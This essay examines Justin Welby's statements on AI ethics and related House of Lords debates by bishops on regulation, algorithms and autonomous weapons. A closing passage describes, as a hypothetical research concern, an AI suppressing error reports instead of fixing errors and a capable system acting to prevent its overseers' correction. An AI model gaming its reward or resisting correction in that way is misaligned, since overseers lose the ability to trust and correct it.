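# Justin Welby on the ethics and risks of artificial intelligence

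## Justin Welby, his office and his statements on AI

Justin Welby (born 1956) was Archbishop of Canterbury, the senior bishop of the Church of England, from 2013 until January 2025. He is not a specialist in artificial intelligence, and no known speech of his takes AI as its main subject. He discussed it in a handful of passages, most of them shorter than a page, in speeches on schools, the state of the church and the state of the world. He also made one short statement when he signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary set of principles that the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in February 2020. The passages are of interest mainly because of the office he held, but also because they express a fairly consistent view of human worth.

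After studying history and law at Cambridge, Welby spent eleven years in the oil industry, five in Paris and six in London, where he became treasurer of the exploration company Enterprise Oil. He left in 1989 to train as a priest, although a bishop had told him he had no future in the church. He recounted the bishop's remark in an interview with Lord McFall, the Lord Speaker, who presides over the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *Archbishop of Canterbury*, 2024). At theological college he wrote a dissertation on whether a company, as distinct from the people in it, can sin, and turned it into a booklet, *Can Companies Sin?*, in 1992. He argued that the way people build an organisation makes the right choice easier or harder for everyone inside it.

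Welby then did parish work, followed by reconciliation work in places of conflict, based at Coventry Cathedral. He became Dean of Liverpool in 2007, Bishop of Durham in 2011 and archbishop in 2013. He had also joined the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards before his appointment to Canterbury, and he told McFall that he stayed on it afterwards because the work fascinated him. He said of the banks that "people will always be tempted by very large sums of money". This background makes it less surprising that ownership and profit came up when he spoke about AI. His resignation took effect on 6 January 2025, after an independent inquiry, the Makin Review, criticised his failure to pursue allegations of abuse against the barrister John Smyth.

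### Where he spoke, and with what authority

Twenty-six Church of England bishops, the Lords Spiritual, sit in the House of Lords, the upper house of the UK Parliament. Welby sat there from 2012, first as Bishop of Durham and then as Archbishop of Canterbury. The Lords can amend bills and send them back to the elected House of Commons, but according to Welby it can block outright only a bill that would extend the life of a Parliament. An archbishop does not control how the other bishops vote. They have no whip (a party manager who tells members how to vote), and Welby told McFall that their votes quite often cancel one another out.

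By recent custom, the archbishop leads a Lords debate each December. Welby's was on education in 2017 and freedom of speech in 2021. UK Parliament's *Lords debates role of education in society* (2017) describes the education debate as a general one, in which members discuss current issues and draw the government's attention to their concerns. Such a debate does not bind the government, so the archbishop has to persuade, and his listeners may know far more than he does. After leaving office, Welby told Bishop Rob Wright in the podcast episode *Faith in the Public Square with Bishop Justin Welby* that when he first entered the House, he was warned that a world expert would be listening whatever subject he spoke on. He found the place "terrifying". He thought a bishop's job there was to speak from a sense of what a good and holy society looks like, without defending the church's own interests.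 He admitted that bishops had failed at this before, citing their votes against the Great Reform Bill of the 1830s, which widened the right to vote.

The archbishop has a more formal standing at the General Synod, the Church of England's national assembly, where he is one of two presidents, along with the Archbishop of York, and gives presidential addresses. But the Synod makes church law by the votes of its bishops, clergy and lay members, and an address is neither a law nor a proposal for one. The Church of England's *Report of Proceedings 2020* (2021) records that after Welby's February 2020 address, which touches on AI, the chair thanked him and moved on to an item about the Channel Islands. There was no motion or vote, so his remarks on AI did not become church policy simply because he made them.

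Welby had the least authority over his largest audience, the Anglican Communion, a worldwide group of self-governing churches with an estimated 86 to 96 million members. These churches recognise the Archbishop of Canterbury as a focus of unity, but he has no power to give them orders. He can invite their bishops to the Lambeth Conference, held roughly every ten years, but he can't make them come. In 2020 Welby told the Synod that three of the Communion's provinces (its member churches) had refused and 37 were sending people. When the conference met in 2022, after the pandemic had delayed it twice, bishops from Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda stayed away. Those who came discussed ten "Lambeth Calls", including one on science and faith, and each province remained free to decide what to do about them.

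McFall suggested to Welby that an archbishop has no power but responsibility for everything, and Welby called that "more or less accurate". He signed the Rome Call on behalf of the Church of England, but he had no power to commit the Anglican churches of Kenya or Canada to it.

### Dignity, the common good and fullness of life

Three ideas from Christian teaching do most of the work in Welby's remarks on technology.

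The oldest comes from the first chapter of Genesis, in which God makes human beings in his own image. Christians have long taken this to mean that every person has a worth that no other person conferred and none can withdraw. They disagree about what the image consists in. One long tradition, which includes Augustine and Aquinas, located it in the rational mind. Other theologians have located it in the relationship God sets up with people, or in the task of looking after the earth. The disagreement matters here. If the image simply were reasoning power, a person with a severe learning disability would seem to have less of it, and a machine that reasoned well would start to look like a candidate. (Defenders of the older view have replies to this, mostly to the effect that what counts is the kind of creature one is.)

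Welby holds that people have dignity because they are human, before they have done anything, and he does not base it on their ability to reason. In the statement that the Rome Call (2024) published when he signed, he spoke of the dignity of every human being, "created by God, not for profit or productivity". He based dignity there on creation, without using the phrase "image of God". After leaving office, he told Wright that thinking through the incarnation, the belief that God became human in Jesus, points to "the immense dignity of being human".

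A firm might buy software that does its bookkeeper's weekly work in a minute. If her value is her output, it has collapsed, even though she hasn't changed. On Welby's view, her worth is the same as before, and would be the same if she had never been able to add up. This doesn't oblige the firm to keep paying her to do sums, but it does rule out concluding that she matters less because she produces less, and therefore that what happens to her next is nobody's concern.

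One of Welby's daughters has some learning difficulties. He told Wright that forty or fifty years ago the church would have had no place for her, and that people would probably have urged her parents to put her in a home. Now churches welcome her and ask her to contribute. He meant this as good news about the church and wasn't talking about machines, but it shows that the question of how worth relates to ability was personal for him.

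Plenty of people believe in equal human worth without holding the doctrines behind Welby's argument. They reach it through Kant, for instance, or human rights law. This weakens the objection that most people in Britain no longer hold those doctrines. Welby's real disagreement is with people who think human worth comes in degrees. A more awkward problem is that equal worth alone gives very little guidance on what to do. It doesn't determine who should own a technology or who should get the money from it.

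Welby drew on the idea of the common good, meaning the conditions that let everyone in a society flourish, as opposed to the gain of some. He took it largely from Catholic social teaching, the body of Catholic thought on work, property and the state. When McFall spoke of "common need", Welby said that the common good was very different. He explained it as the question of what would spread the benefits of a very wealthy society "with justice and righteousness". Common need presumably concerns only whether people have enough to get by. The common good also concerns how a society shares what it has beyond that, so the idea applies readily to AI, which may make a few companies very rich.

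Welby had earlier applied the idea to skills. In the 2017 education debate, which Church in Parliament's *Archbishop leads Lords debate on the role of education* (2017) prints in full, he complained that "utilitarianism rules" in schools without a shared sense of values. He said that skills had once been talents people held in trust for everyone, but were turning into private possessions. His target was the habit of judging an education by the earnings it leads to, so the word "utilitarianism" is a little unfair. The philosophical theory of that name counts everybody's happiness equally, and a strict utilitarian might be as keen as Welby to spread the benefits.

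The third idea is Jesus's promise in John's Gospel (10:10) that he came so that people might have life "in all its fullness". Welby saw this as the purpose of education. He wanted every person, "regardless of their ability", to grow in wisdom and learn skills, but also to develop the character and the spiritual, intellectual and emotional resources to live a good life, both alone and in a community.

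There is some tension between this and the point about dignity. Dignity, as Welby used it, doesn't depend on what anyone can do, whereas a full life seems to consist partly in doing things, and in getting better at them. He was not against ability. In the same speech he said that schooling would fail if it neglected the less able, and also if it held back the most able in the name of "levelling out". The two ideas fit together if dignity is the reason everyone is owed the chance of a full life, and not a prize for achieving one. Applied to AI, that gives a test which is neither for nor against the technology. A tool that helps a pupil learn to write would pass. One that wrote everything for her, so that she never learned, might not, however good the essays were. (The example is not Welby's, and he never spelled the test out in this form.)

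### What he said, and when

The known statements in which he mentioned AI while in office are these:

- 8 December 2017, House of Lords: one sentence in a speech on education, with AI first in a list of ten technologies.
- 10 February 2020, General Synod: two short paragraphs on AI, biotechnology and disability in a presidential address.
- 29 July 2022, Lambeth Conference: a passage on science and technology in a keynote address to bishops.
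- 30 April 2024, Rome: a statement of about 160 words on signing the Rome Call.
- 2 October 2024, interview with the Lord Speaker: a passing remark on the expertise of the House of Lords.

Such a list could easily omit a sermon or a broadcast remark, though probably not a major speech. Only the Rome statement was prompted by AI, and even the Lambeth address began with other subjects. Welby's *Keynote Address at Lambeth Conference* (2022) opens with a prayer that everyone there would leave wanting friendship with Jesus Christ. His main complaint, according to Church Times' *There are lions to fear and to tame, Welby tells bishops* (2022), was that the Communion spent too much time on its own disagreements. The extracts on science and technology in the Diocese of Oxford's *Science and faith and the Lambeth Conference* cover cancer treatment, the Covid-19 vaccine and self-driving cars before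 turning to machines that hold a conversation.

Welby's October 2024 remark to McFall offered no opinion on AI itself. He was explaining what the Lords is good for, and gave AI as an example of a subject on which some member is bound to be a leading authority. Later in the interview he named fast-growing inequality and war as the great threats to the world, and spoke of climate change and migration alongside them. He did not include AI, though he had signed the Rome Call five months earlier. The omission gives some idea of where AI stood among his worries, but it is thin evidence because he was answering a question about young people off the cuff.

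Since leaving office, he appears to have said nothing in public about AI, though he may have discussed it at an event that nobody transcribed. His 48-minute conversation with Wright covers the incarnation, immigration, the royal family and the persecution of a Vietnamese archbishop, but not AI. He still takes part in public debate. Christian Today's *Justin Welby says government reparations for slavery a ‘moral evil’* reported in November 2026 on an article he had written for *The Independent* against making British taxpayers pay reparations to Caribbean nations.

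On 5 June 2026, Sarah Mullally, Welby's successor as Archbishop of Canterbury, led a House of Lords debate on the human impact of AI. Her speech, published on the website of the Archbishop of Canterbury (2026), is easy to credit to Welby by mistake. Near the start, she said that God created human beings "in his own image", the phrase Welby had left out of his statement in Rome.

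## Welby and the bishops on technology in the House of Lords

Welby never led a Lords debate on AI, though Mullally led one in 2026. He came closest in two debates on other subjects, education in 2017 and free speech in 2021. When the House debated AI itself, other bishops spoke for the church, above all Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. They were usually more definite than Welby about what they wanted the government to do.

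### Schools and the fourth industrial revolution

Welby began the education debate of 8 December 2017 by noting that Joshua Watson founded the National Society, which set up church schools for the children of the poor, in 1811, the same year the Luddites began breaking textile machinery. In his view, the Luddites feared that new machines would make them redundant. Two centuries later, he said, different technologies threatened long-established patterns of work. He called this the "fourth industrial revolution", the World Economic Forum's name for the changes brought by AI, robotics, biotechnology and related technologies. He said that working out how schools, colleges and universities could prepare people for it, and how social security could hold society together, was "among the greatest challenges facing this generation" and the next.

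His answer was mostly about education. In the text that Church in Parliament published, he said that governments had neglected further education since at least 1944, and he blamed the class system. He wanted training suited to each person's aptitude, more prestige for technical subjects, lifelong learning, and a set of values shared by schools. He worried most about children who were already behind. Among white British pupils on free school meals, 32% of girls and 28% of boys got five good GCSEs, which put them third from bottom of 18 groups. He concluded that they were very likely to be among the least prepared for a world that needed science, numeracy and computing.

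This remedy makes sense if machines create new tasks as they take over old ones, and people can learn the new ones in a reasonable time. The children Welby worried about would then need training most. But the Luddites are an awkward example for him, because many of them were already highly skilled. The croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, had spent years learning their trade, and machines made it worth less. Better schools might have helped a cropper's children, but they wouldn't have done much for a cropper who was already forty-five.

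Social security might have helped him. Welby mentioned it but made no proposal about whether benefits should be higher, last longer or cover the cost of retraining. He came closest to saying who should pay in his closing speech, when he discussed apprenticeships. Employers kept telling church schools that they wanted "work ready" recruits. Welby asked which of the peers had been work ready on their first day, and said that employers had a duty to build up people's skills from the first day to the last. This answers the question of who should fund lifelong learning, but only for people who have an employer.

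The remedy also assumes that machines will leave enough skilled work for people to move into. In 2017 this was a common assumption, and Croft made much the same one a year later. It looks less safe now that AI does more of the work that people might have retrained for. (Welby's broader idea of education holds up better here than his narrower one. If school is for living a full life, it is worth having even if the jobs never turn up. But it doesn't pay the rent.)

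### Free speech and the algorithms

In the free speech debate of 10 December 2021, Welby discussed one of the most common uses of artificial intelligence, though he didn't use the term. Social media companies sell their users' attention to advertisers, so they use software to predict which posts will hold each user's attention and show those posts first. If anger holds attention, the software will tend to promote angry posts, even if nobody intends it to.

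Welby valued free speech mainly as a means to a just and generous society, and he wanted it to be "not just frank speech but fitting speech". He borrowed the phrase "heckler's veto" from the historian Timothy Garton Ash to describe the power to silence people by shouting them down. Church of England in Parliament's *Archbishop leads debate on freedom of speech* (2021) gives his opening and closing remarks, in which he argued that bots (automated accounts), hacking and fake websites had turned this veto from an irritation into a threat to social stability. People who expect thousands of abusive replies may keep quiet, and bots let a small group produce that many easily.

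He criticised the companies for letting "impersonal and market-driven algorithms" determine how much variety people come across. He said that legislation and social pressure "must stand against the commodification of speech", because speech stops building a community when people buy and sell it. He also said that social media had given a voice to people whom nobody used to hear, and that in many countries it was the main support of struggles for freedom.

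Welby was cautious about legislation. He welcomed the government's plans to tackle online harms, but said that regulation alone could not be the answer and warned against trying to "legislate ourselves to good behaviour". He supported criminal penalties for inciting violence, alongside the existing law of defamation. Beyond that he wanted education and a culture that encourages good speech. He had shown similar caution in 2017, when he objected to a plan to make small village Sunday schools register with the state and warned that to people who favour regulation "every problem looks as though it needs a rule book". This caution is in tension with his demand that legislation should resist the commodification of speech, and he never said what such a law would contain.

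Several peers wanted stronger legislation, according to the Hansard record of the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Freedom of Speech* (2021). Croft complained that the big technology companies largely set their own rules and judged their own compliance. He wanted them to have a duty of care to individuals and society, check users' ages, submit their algorithms to scrutiny and spend more of their advertising profits on protecting vulnerable people. He also asked the government to consider a public service social network modelled on the BBC. Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, said that companies had argued for far too long that they should not be accountable for the design of their services. Lord Faulks, who chaired the press regulator IPSO, contrasted newspapers, which answer to a regulator, with social media, where algorithms do the editing for commercial ends.

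Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights online, cited an internal Facebook review from 2016, which found that 64% of people who joined an extremist group did so because the company's algorithm had recommended it. She also cited Twitter's removal of 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol, which cut QAnon conspiracy material on the platform by 70% to 80%. The Facebook figure doesn't measure how many people would have found such groups anyway. The Twitter figure is better evidence for her argument, since it shows that a company could greatly reduce the problem once it chose to.

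Welby's point about good behaviour is right about users, but it mostly doesn't apply to these proposals. A rule that a company must check whether its software recommends extremist groups is closer to a rule about car brakes than to an attempt to make people kinder. Kidron compared the platforms to a car without brakes. Welby could have made this argument himself, because what he had written about the design of companies in *Can Companies Sin?* seems just as true of a social network.

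He had also cited Martin Luther King as saying that we cannot restrain hatred but can restrain haters, and called this "the limit of law". Lord Wallace of Tankerness, then Moderator of the Church of Scotland's General Assembly, quoted another line from King, that morality cannot be legislated for "but behaviour can be regulated". Wallace agreed with Welby that laws don't change hearts, but the line he added helps the other side more than it helps Welby.

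Baroness Fox of Buckley thought regulation was the greater danger. She called the government's Online Safety Bill "a frightening legislative threat to free speech" because it could lead companies to censor lawful speech on the grounds that it might cause psychological harm. The minister, Lord Parkinson, replied that the bill would not require companies to remove legal content or stop adults from posting it. This only partly answers her worry, because a company that fears a fine may remove more than the law requires.

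By the end of the debate Welby had moved some way towards Croft. He said Croft had set out what he himself had "referred to too briefly", and that the algorithms come from money and profit and owe more to hatred than to courtesy. He also agreed with Lord Sentamu, the former Archbishop of York, about the importance of law. But he backed no particular measure. Parliament passed the bill in 2023 and made Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, responsible for enforcing it. By then the government had dropped the planned duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults.

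### What the bishops asked for on AI

Croft's work on AI began with a Lords select committee that studied the subject for nine months. Its April 2018 report concluded that Britain should put ethics at the centre of AI (UK Parliament, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee*, 2018). When the House debated the report on 19 November 2018, Croft said he had at first lain awake worrying about conscious machines, killer robots and artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking). He had come to think these were "probably more than a generation away", and now lay awake over how AI was already being used. Few people who follow the field today would say general intelligence is that far off.

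His example of a present danger was the Dearne Valley in South Yorkshire, where warehouses and call centres had replaced the coal mines and where he expected AI to disrupt work again within ten years. In the speech, which Church of England in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford calls for vigorous public debate* (2018) reproduces, he asked the government to affirm the committee's five principles for an AI code:

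- AI should serve the common good and benefit humanity, not the profit of a few.
- People should be able to understand how AI systems reach decisions, and the systems should be fair.
- AI should not diminish people's data rights or privacy.
- Everyone should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI.
- No machine should have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

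He said education was "the only antidote we discovered" to disruption at work, a position very close to Welby's the year before. At this stage he did not insist on regulation either, but wanted government and civil society to encourage good practice.

Croft also spent three years on the founding board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body meant to bring together ethics, public opinion and technology policy, as he recalled in the Diocese of Oxford's *AI in the UK* (2022). In July 2023 he told the Lords that the centre had begun well, but that ministers had never given it legal independence and it had become less and less central to the government's thinking. The minister, Viscount Camrose, replied that it still led the government's work on trustworthy uses of data and AI. Seven months later the government dropped "ethics" from its name and called it the Responsible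 Technology Adoption Unit.

Lord Ravensdale, an engineer, opened that July 2023 debate on advanced AI with the possibility of a superintelligence that far exceeds human ability in every area, and compared it to the arrival of Cortés among the Aztecs (Hansard text at Parallel Parliament, 2023). According to Church of England in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate* (2023), Croft quoted Pope John Paul II's fear that technology could become a means of self-destruction, but the outcomes he described himself were bias, inequality, less fulfilling work and "human enslavement to algorithms". He argued that risk assessment and regulation must both be based on ethics, and asked ministers to commit to the precautionary principle, under which a serious risk of harm is reason enough to hold back.

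The Archbishop of York, Stephen Cottrell, had a narrower question. On 26 June 2023 he asked whether the government would invite people from civil society, as well as business leaders, to its AI summit that autumn. Camrose had not settled the guest list, but he promised "a broad church", in the exchange recorded by Church of England in Parliament's *Archbishop of York asks about role of civil societies* (2023). (Hansard styles both archbishops "the most reverend Primate", which makes it easy to credit this question to Welby.)

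The firmest demand for regulation came from the Bishop of Worcester, John Inge, on 22 March 2024, when the House debated Lord Holmes's private member's bill to set up an AI authority. Inge argued that the more a new tool threatens human dignity, the more carefully government should regulate it, and that government has a particular duty to people who cannot protect themselves. He called the voluntary code ministers relied on "surely inadequate", arguing that the big companies had repeatedly put profit before their users' safety. Church of England in Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2024) records him asking for compulsory rules, financial penalties for companies that deliberately break them, and a regulator funded by the industry.

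Inge shared Welby's premises but derived a policy from them by adding a claim about how companies have behaved. Someone who accepts everything he says about dignity could still dispute that claim, or think a new authority is the wrong remedy. The Holmes bill never became law. In July 2025, in an exchange that also involved the Bishop of Newcastle, the science minister Lord Vallance said the government was still developing a consultation on AI legislation (Parallel Parliament, *4 Lord Bishop of Newcastle debates*).

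### Weapons

Another Lords committee, which included the then Bishop of Coventry, studied AI in weapon systems. Its chairman, Lord Lisvane, introduced its report to the House on 19 April 2024 and asked for an international agreement, human control at every stage of a weapon's life, and a ban on AI in the command of nuclear weapons (Hansard text at Parallel Parliament, 2024). He also wanted an official definition of an autonomous weapon, roughly one that can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The government accepted that nobody can hand accountability to a machine, but it would not adopt a definition and thought existing humanitarian law sufficient.

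The Bishop of Newcastle, Helen-Ann Hartley, judged the military use of AI by the Christian just war tradition, which requires that force be proportionate and that soldiers distinguish between fighters and civilians. Church of England in Parliament's *Bishop of Newcastle emphasises importance of caution and public endorsement* reports that she feared commanders would shift moral decisions onto a system with no moral capacity. She mentioned a database that had picked out 37,000 potential targets, and quoted an intelligence officer who said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier. She didn't ask for a ban, and thought AI might reduce civilian deaths if a human bore responsibility for each action.

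It is not obvious how that would work in every case. Lord Hamilton, a former defence minister, pointed to Phalanx, a naval gun that saves sailors' lives by detecting and shooting at incoming missiles by itself. When a missile is seconds away, no officer can weigh each shot, so responsibility would have to rest with whoever switched the system on and set its limits. In May 2022, Croft had gone further than Hartley by calling for a United Nations treaty to limit "killer robots", in a speech that Church of England in Parliament published as *Bishop of Oxford speaks in a debate on artificial intelligence* (2022).

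In his own defence speech on 19 May 2021, Welby responded to a government review of foreign and defence policy. He argued for peacebuilding and a return to the full aid budget, and opposed a plan to increase the number of nuclear warheads. He objected even more strongly to the government's "deliberate ambiguity" about when it would use nuclear weapons, which he said raised the risk of "disastrous miscalculation". He did not mention AI or autonomous weapons, but Lisvane had a similar worry about AI in nuclear command, that it would shorten the time for decisions and officers might mistake its guesses for facts. Welby did not make this connection in the Lords, though he touched on weapons technology at the Lambeth Conference in 2022.

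### Welby's absence

Welby was not among the 21 speakers UK Parliament listed for the March 2024 debate, where Inge was the only bishop. He did not speak on AI weapons that April either. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Archbishop of Canterbury debates involving the Ministry of Defence* shows a single contribution by him in the 2019–2024 Parliament, the one from May 2021. No speech by him has been found in the AI debates of November 2018 or July 2023.

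A large part of the explanation is probably that the bishops divide subjects among themselves and AI was Croft's. Welby openly deferred to him in 2021 and praised his expertise. In May 2022 Croft credited Welby with leading the formation of the Anglican Communion Science Commission, so Welby was working on science outside the chamber. But Welby also had his own debate in most Decembers and could choose its subject. On 14 December 2018, less than four weeks after the House had debated AI, he led one on reconciliation in foreign policy, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *King’s Speech* (2024). He chose asylum in 2022 and family life in 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. These were reasonable choices, and reconciliation had been much of his life's work, but they suggest that AI was never near the top of his priorities.

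### Mullally's debate in 2026

Welby's successor, Mullally, made AI the subject of the debate she led on 5 June 2026, which Church Times' *Leader comment* (2026) noted was her first as archbishop. It came soon after Pope Leo's encyclical on AI. Government Whips' Office's *Speakers' Lists for Debates* (2026) lists 47 names for the debate. AI was a far more pressing subject by then than in 2017, which partly explains why Mullally gave it more prominence than Welby had.

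She asked what it means to be human, what gives life meaning, and what truth is. The last is Pontius Pilate's question to Jesus, which Welby had also used in 2021. She also said that chatbots invent information at least 3% of the time and in some cases 27%, but those figures match ones the company Vectara published in late 2023, so they describe much older systems.

When she called regulation "wholly inadequate" in her speech, she was referring to chatbots that let users act out incest, rape and child sexual abuse, which researchers at Durham University had reported on. She said existing regulation could not prevent those harms, but she did not extend that judgment to AI regulation as a whole. Unlike Inge, she did not propose a law. The speech, as published by the Archbishop of Canterbury, ends by calling on developers, business owners and families to use AI in the service of others, even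 when this requires some sacrifice. This is close to Welby's hope in 2021 that character would do what law could not. In July she asked ministers how they would keep public confidence in AI-generated vaccines.

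## The 2020 and 2022 addresses on AI, inequality and war

When Welby discussed AI in his addresses to church assemblies, he asked whether it was a lion, an image from the First Letter of Peter in the New Testament. The letter tells church leaders to look after their people as shepherds and warns that the devil prowls like a roaring lion, looking for someone to devour. Welby told the General Synod on 10 February 2020 that Christians usually read this as a warning to individuals, but that Peter was warning the churches as a group.

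He had just been in Kenya, where Archbishop Jackson Ole Sapit described his first night guarding the herds as a boy. Sapit's friends had told him a roaring lion was about to charge, so he spent the night terrified. In the morning they explained that lions roar while they wander looking for prey, and go quiet when they stalk it.

In the transcript published by Anglican Ink (2020), Welby listed climate change, poverty and modern slavery among the possible faces of the lion. He compared AI, machine learning and biotechnology to "shadowy" animals that people could hear in the dark but not yet identify. They might turn out to be aids to the shepherd, "useful elephants if rightly used", or the lion that makes the world more unjust and unequal.

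Part of Welby's reason for not deciding was ignorance. He had warned against making a lion out of shadows and against missing one that had crept up, and someone who knows little about a new technology can easily make either mistake. His words "if rightly used" suggest a second reason: the outcome depends on what people do. Studying AI can show what it is but not how people will behave once they have it, so Welby's advice to engage with the science and learn from it helps more with the first problem than the second. The address contained nothing as specific as the new study that Barrhead News described at the end of its report on the speech, in which the Committee on Standards in Public Life found "notable deficiencies" in the rules for AI in the public sector and called for more openness about when government uses it.

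### Reshaping people

In 2020, Welby raised the possibility that machine learning and biotechnology together might let people, or a government, shape human beings to order. He asked whether society would decide to reshape people so that nobody had a disability, and then asked, "What does that say about the humanity of those who have different abilities"?

Bioethicists call this the expressivist objection. A programme to ensure there are no more people with a certain condition seems to express a low opinion of the people who have it. The usual reply is that one can want to be rid of a condition without looking down on anyone. Doctors vaccinate children against polio so that nobody will be paralysed by it, and few polio survivors take this as an insult.

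Welby would presumably accept the reply in that case, since he told the Lambeth Conference in 2022 that he hoped to see diseases eradicated. He therefore needed to distinguish disease from disability, which would be hard, and he didn't do so. Many Deaf people see themselves as a community with its own language and don't regard deafness as an illness, but hardly anyone would deny that Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills children by about age five, is an illness.

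The question shows that dignity, for Welby, limits what people may do with a technology even when it works perfectly and everyone can afford it. It would still apply to a gene-editing service that was free to all parents and so posed no threat to equal access. Later in the address he said that every Christian is a "living stone" in the church, whatever their abilities.

### The forecast and the machine soul

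On 29 July 2022 Welby gave the first of his three keynote addresses to the Lambeth Conference. He called science and technology "a new roar" and discussed it before climate change, extremism, war and poverty. He credited Croft and Andrew Briggs, an Oxford scientist, with the forecast that the next 40 years would bring the greatest changes in science and technology in the shortest time in human history.

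He gave no measure for this, and other periods also saw rapid change. The 40 years after 1870, for example, brought the telephone, electric light, the car and the aeroplane. But his argument requires only that change be fast enough that churches which ignore it will have, as he put it in the Lambeth keynote, "nothing to say" to a world whose future depends on it.

Welby then said that machines were already producing conversations that sounded convincingly human, and asked at what point people would say that they were "thinking for themselves and have a soul". The month before the speech, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had said publicly, on religious grounds, that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. ChatGPT came out four months after it.

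Welby left open both whether a machine can think and whether it can have a soul. In much Christian thought, a machine might think and still have no soul. For Aquinas, a soul is what makes a living body alive, and even plants have a simple kind. A chatbot isn't alive, so on this view no conversation could show that it had a soul. Welby's wording suggests a view closer to that of Descartes, who thought that no machine could ever arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, and took this ability as a sign of a rational soul. Chatbots can now do this, so a follower of Descartes has to give up either the test or the belief that machines have no souls. In a 1950 paper, Alan Turing considered the objection that God gives souls to people but not to machines, and replied that God could presumably give a machine a soul if he chose. A believer can hardly deny that, but it doesn't help anyone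 find out whether God has done so.

Welby's view of dignity also leaves open whether a machine could have it. He didn't base human worth on reasoning, so a machine wouldn't acquire that worth merely by starting to reason, and a list of things it did badly wouldn't prove that it lacked that worth. Welby turned to drones in his next sentence without saying what other evidence would count.

### Two paths

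Welby said these changes gave humanity "two possible ways to go". On the first, churches that understand science lead the way, people think the ethical questions through, and countries share what they know. Farmers threatened by global warming learn new ways to grow crops, countries in drought get clean water, and drones help stop wars, bandits and poachers. On the second, the rich take the gains and "the poor suffer the consequences".

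As evidence for the second path, Welby said that rich countries, "to our eternal shame", had failed to share Covid-19 vaccines. He expected the same to happen with other medicines. He hoped that empires of territory would not return, but he predicted empires of financial, scientific and technological power. Episcopal News Service's *Archbishop of Canterbury warns against exploitation of world’s poorest* (2022) opens with this warning. In extracts from his third keynote published by the Diocese of Oxford, he again contrasted technology "captured by the powerful" with technology developed for the common good. The Rome Call likewise asks that AI benefit everyone.

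Sheba Sultan, a university lecturer in Pakistan, described something like the second path in Anglican Communion News Service's *Anglicans respond to ‘Magnifica Humanitas’, the new encyclical by Pope Leo XIV* (2026). She said access to AI in Pakistan increasingly belonged to people who could afford the devices, internet connection and education to use it well.

Still, both paths could happen at once. Mobile phones reached hundreds of millions of poor people and made a few companies enormously rich. AI might do the same. A child in Nairobi could have an excellent free tutor, owned by a firm in California that could start charging for it or switch it off. She would share in the gains but depend on people she couldn't influence. The word "empire" suits this case better than the one Welby described, because empires usually include their subjects, but on unequal terms.

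### Omdurman and autonomous weapons

To illustrate the second path in war, Welby reminded the bishops from Sudan of the Battle of Omdurman, fought near Khartoum in 1898. He said that a small British force had won, although outnumbered six to one, because it had machine guns and its enemies had spears and muskets. He thought this difference would be "as nothing" compared with the one in future wars. One army would control its weapons from offices in its homeland, and the other, with rifles and artillery, would face "fearless and merciless machines".

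Welby's six-to-one ratio is wrong for the armies as a whole. Cartwright, in *Battle of Omdurman*, puts General Kitchener's force at around 25,000 and the opposing Mahdist army at up to 50,000, or about two to one at most. HistoryNet divides Kitchener's army into 8,200 British and 17,600 Sudanese and Egyptian troops, so Welby's ratio is right only for the British troops. It leaves out about two thirds of the winning army, including its Sudanese soldiers, which is odd because Welby was speaking in front of Sudanese bishops.

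The mistake doesn't weaken his main point. At least 11,000 Mahdists died, while Kitchener's army had a few hundred dead and wounded. Cartwright quotes a journalist with the army who wrote that it was "not a battle, but an execution". Artillery, gunboats and fast-firing rifles did much of the killing alongside the machine guns, but they were all part of the same technological advantage.

Welby conflated remotely controlled drones with autonomous weapons. A drone operator in an office is in no danger and may grow careless, but can still decide not to fire. Once a commander has switched on an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody who can show mercy when it attacks. The Bishop of Newcastle expressed a similar fear in the Lords in 2024.

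He also said that drones and autonomous weapons were already deciding wars. This was fair about drones, which had helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia in 2020, but premature about autonomous weapons. Even in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists said that armies' use of armed drones that strike independently was limited to select instances. The UN conference on these weapons in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to work on a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules.

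Welby then predicted that militias with such weapons would "sweep to power", and that rival powers would supply them to fight proxy wars. The danger here is that attack drones have become easy to get, whereas at Omdurman one side had weapons that the other couldn't get in any quantity. Sharing technology more widely, Welby's remedy for medicine and farming, would make this danger worse. Weapons need limits on who may have them and what they may do, and his first path didn't include any. New weapons also don't always favour the rich side, since Ukraine has used cheap drones to hold off a much larger Russian army.

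### Taming the lion

In 2020 Welby left open whether technology was the devil's lion. By 2022 he had decided it wasn't, because "this lion can be transformed", and people could domesticate it and make it serve. He said climate change, however, "can only be killed", or "must be slain" in the version Church Times printed. He expected science and technology to supply most of the means of doing this.

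The obvious reason for the contrast is that people want much of what AI can do, while hardly anyone wants climate change, even if it is well managed. But climate change was itself caused by technology that people had tamed. For two centuries, engines burning coal and oil did what their owners wanted and warmed the planet as a side effect. As a former oil executive, Welby was well placed to notice that a technology can work as its owners intend and still do enormous harm.

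Taming also assumes that people can control AI. On one of Welby's paths the world at large controls it, and on the other the rich do. Neither path includes a system that does things its owners don't want and can't stop.

Many AI researchers think that such a system is possible. Developers train an AI system by strengthening whatever behaviour gets good results, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Suppose a company rewards a program for reducing the number of error reports. The program may learn to fix the errors or to stop the reports from arriving, and for a while the two can look the same. This is an annoyance in a weak program, but a system more capable than its overseers might foresee that they would correct it and act to prevent them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on what a more intelligent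 species decides. People can tame lions because they are cleverer than lions, so Welby's metaphor holds only if people are also cleverer than AI systems, which is in dispute.

His best reply would be that AI systems, unlike lions, exist only because companies choose to make them, and companies could decline to make any that they couldn't control. He had said only that people *can* domesticate technology, and his second path shows that he didn't think a good outcome was certain.

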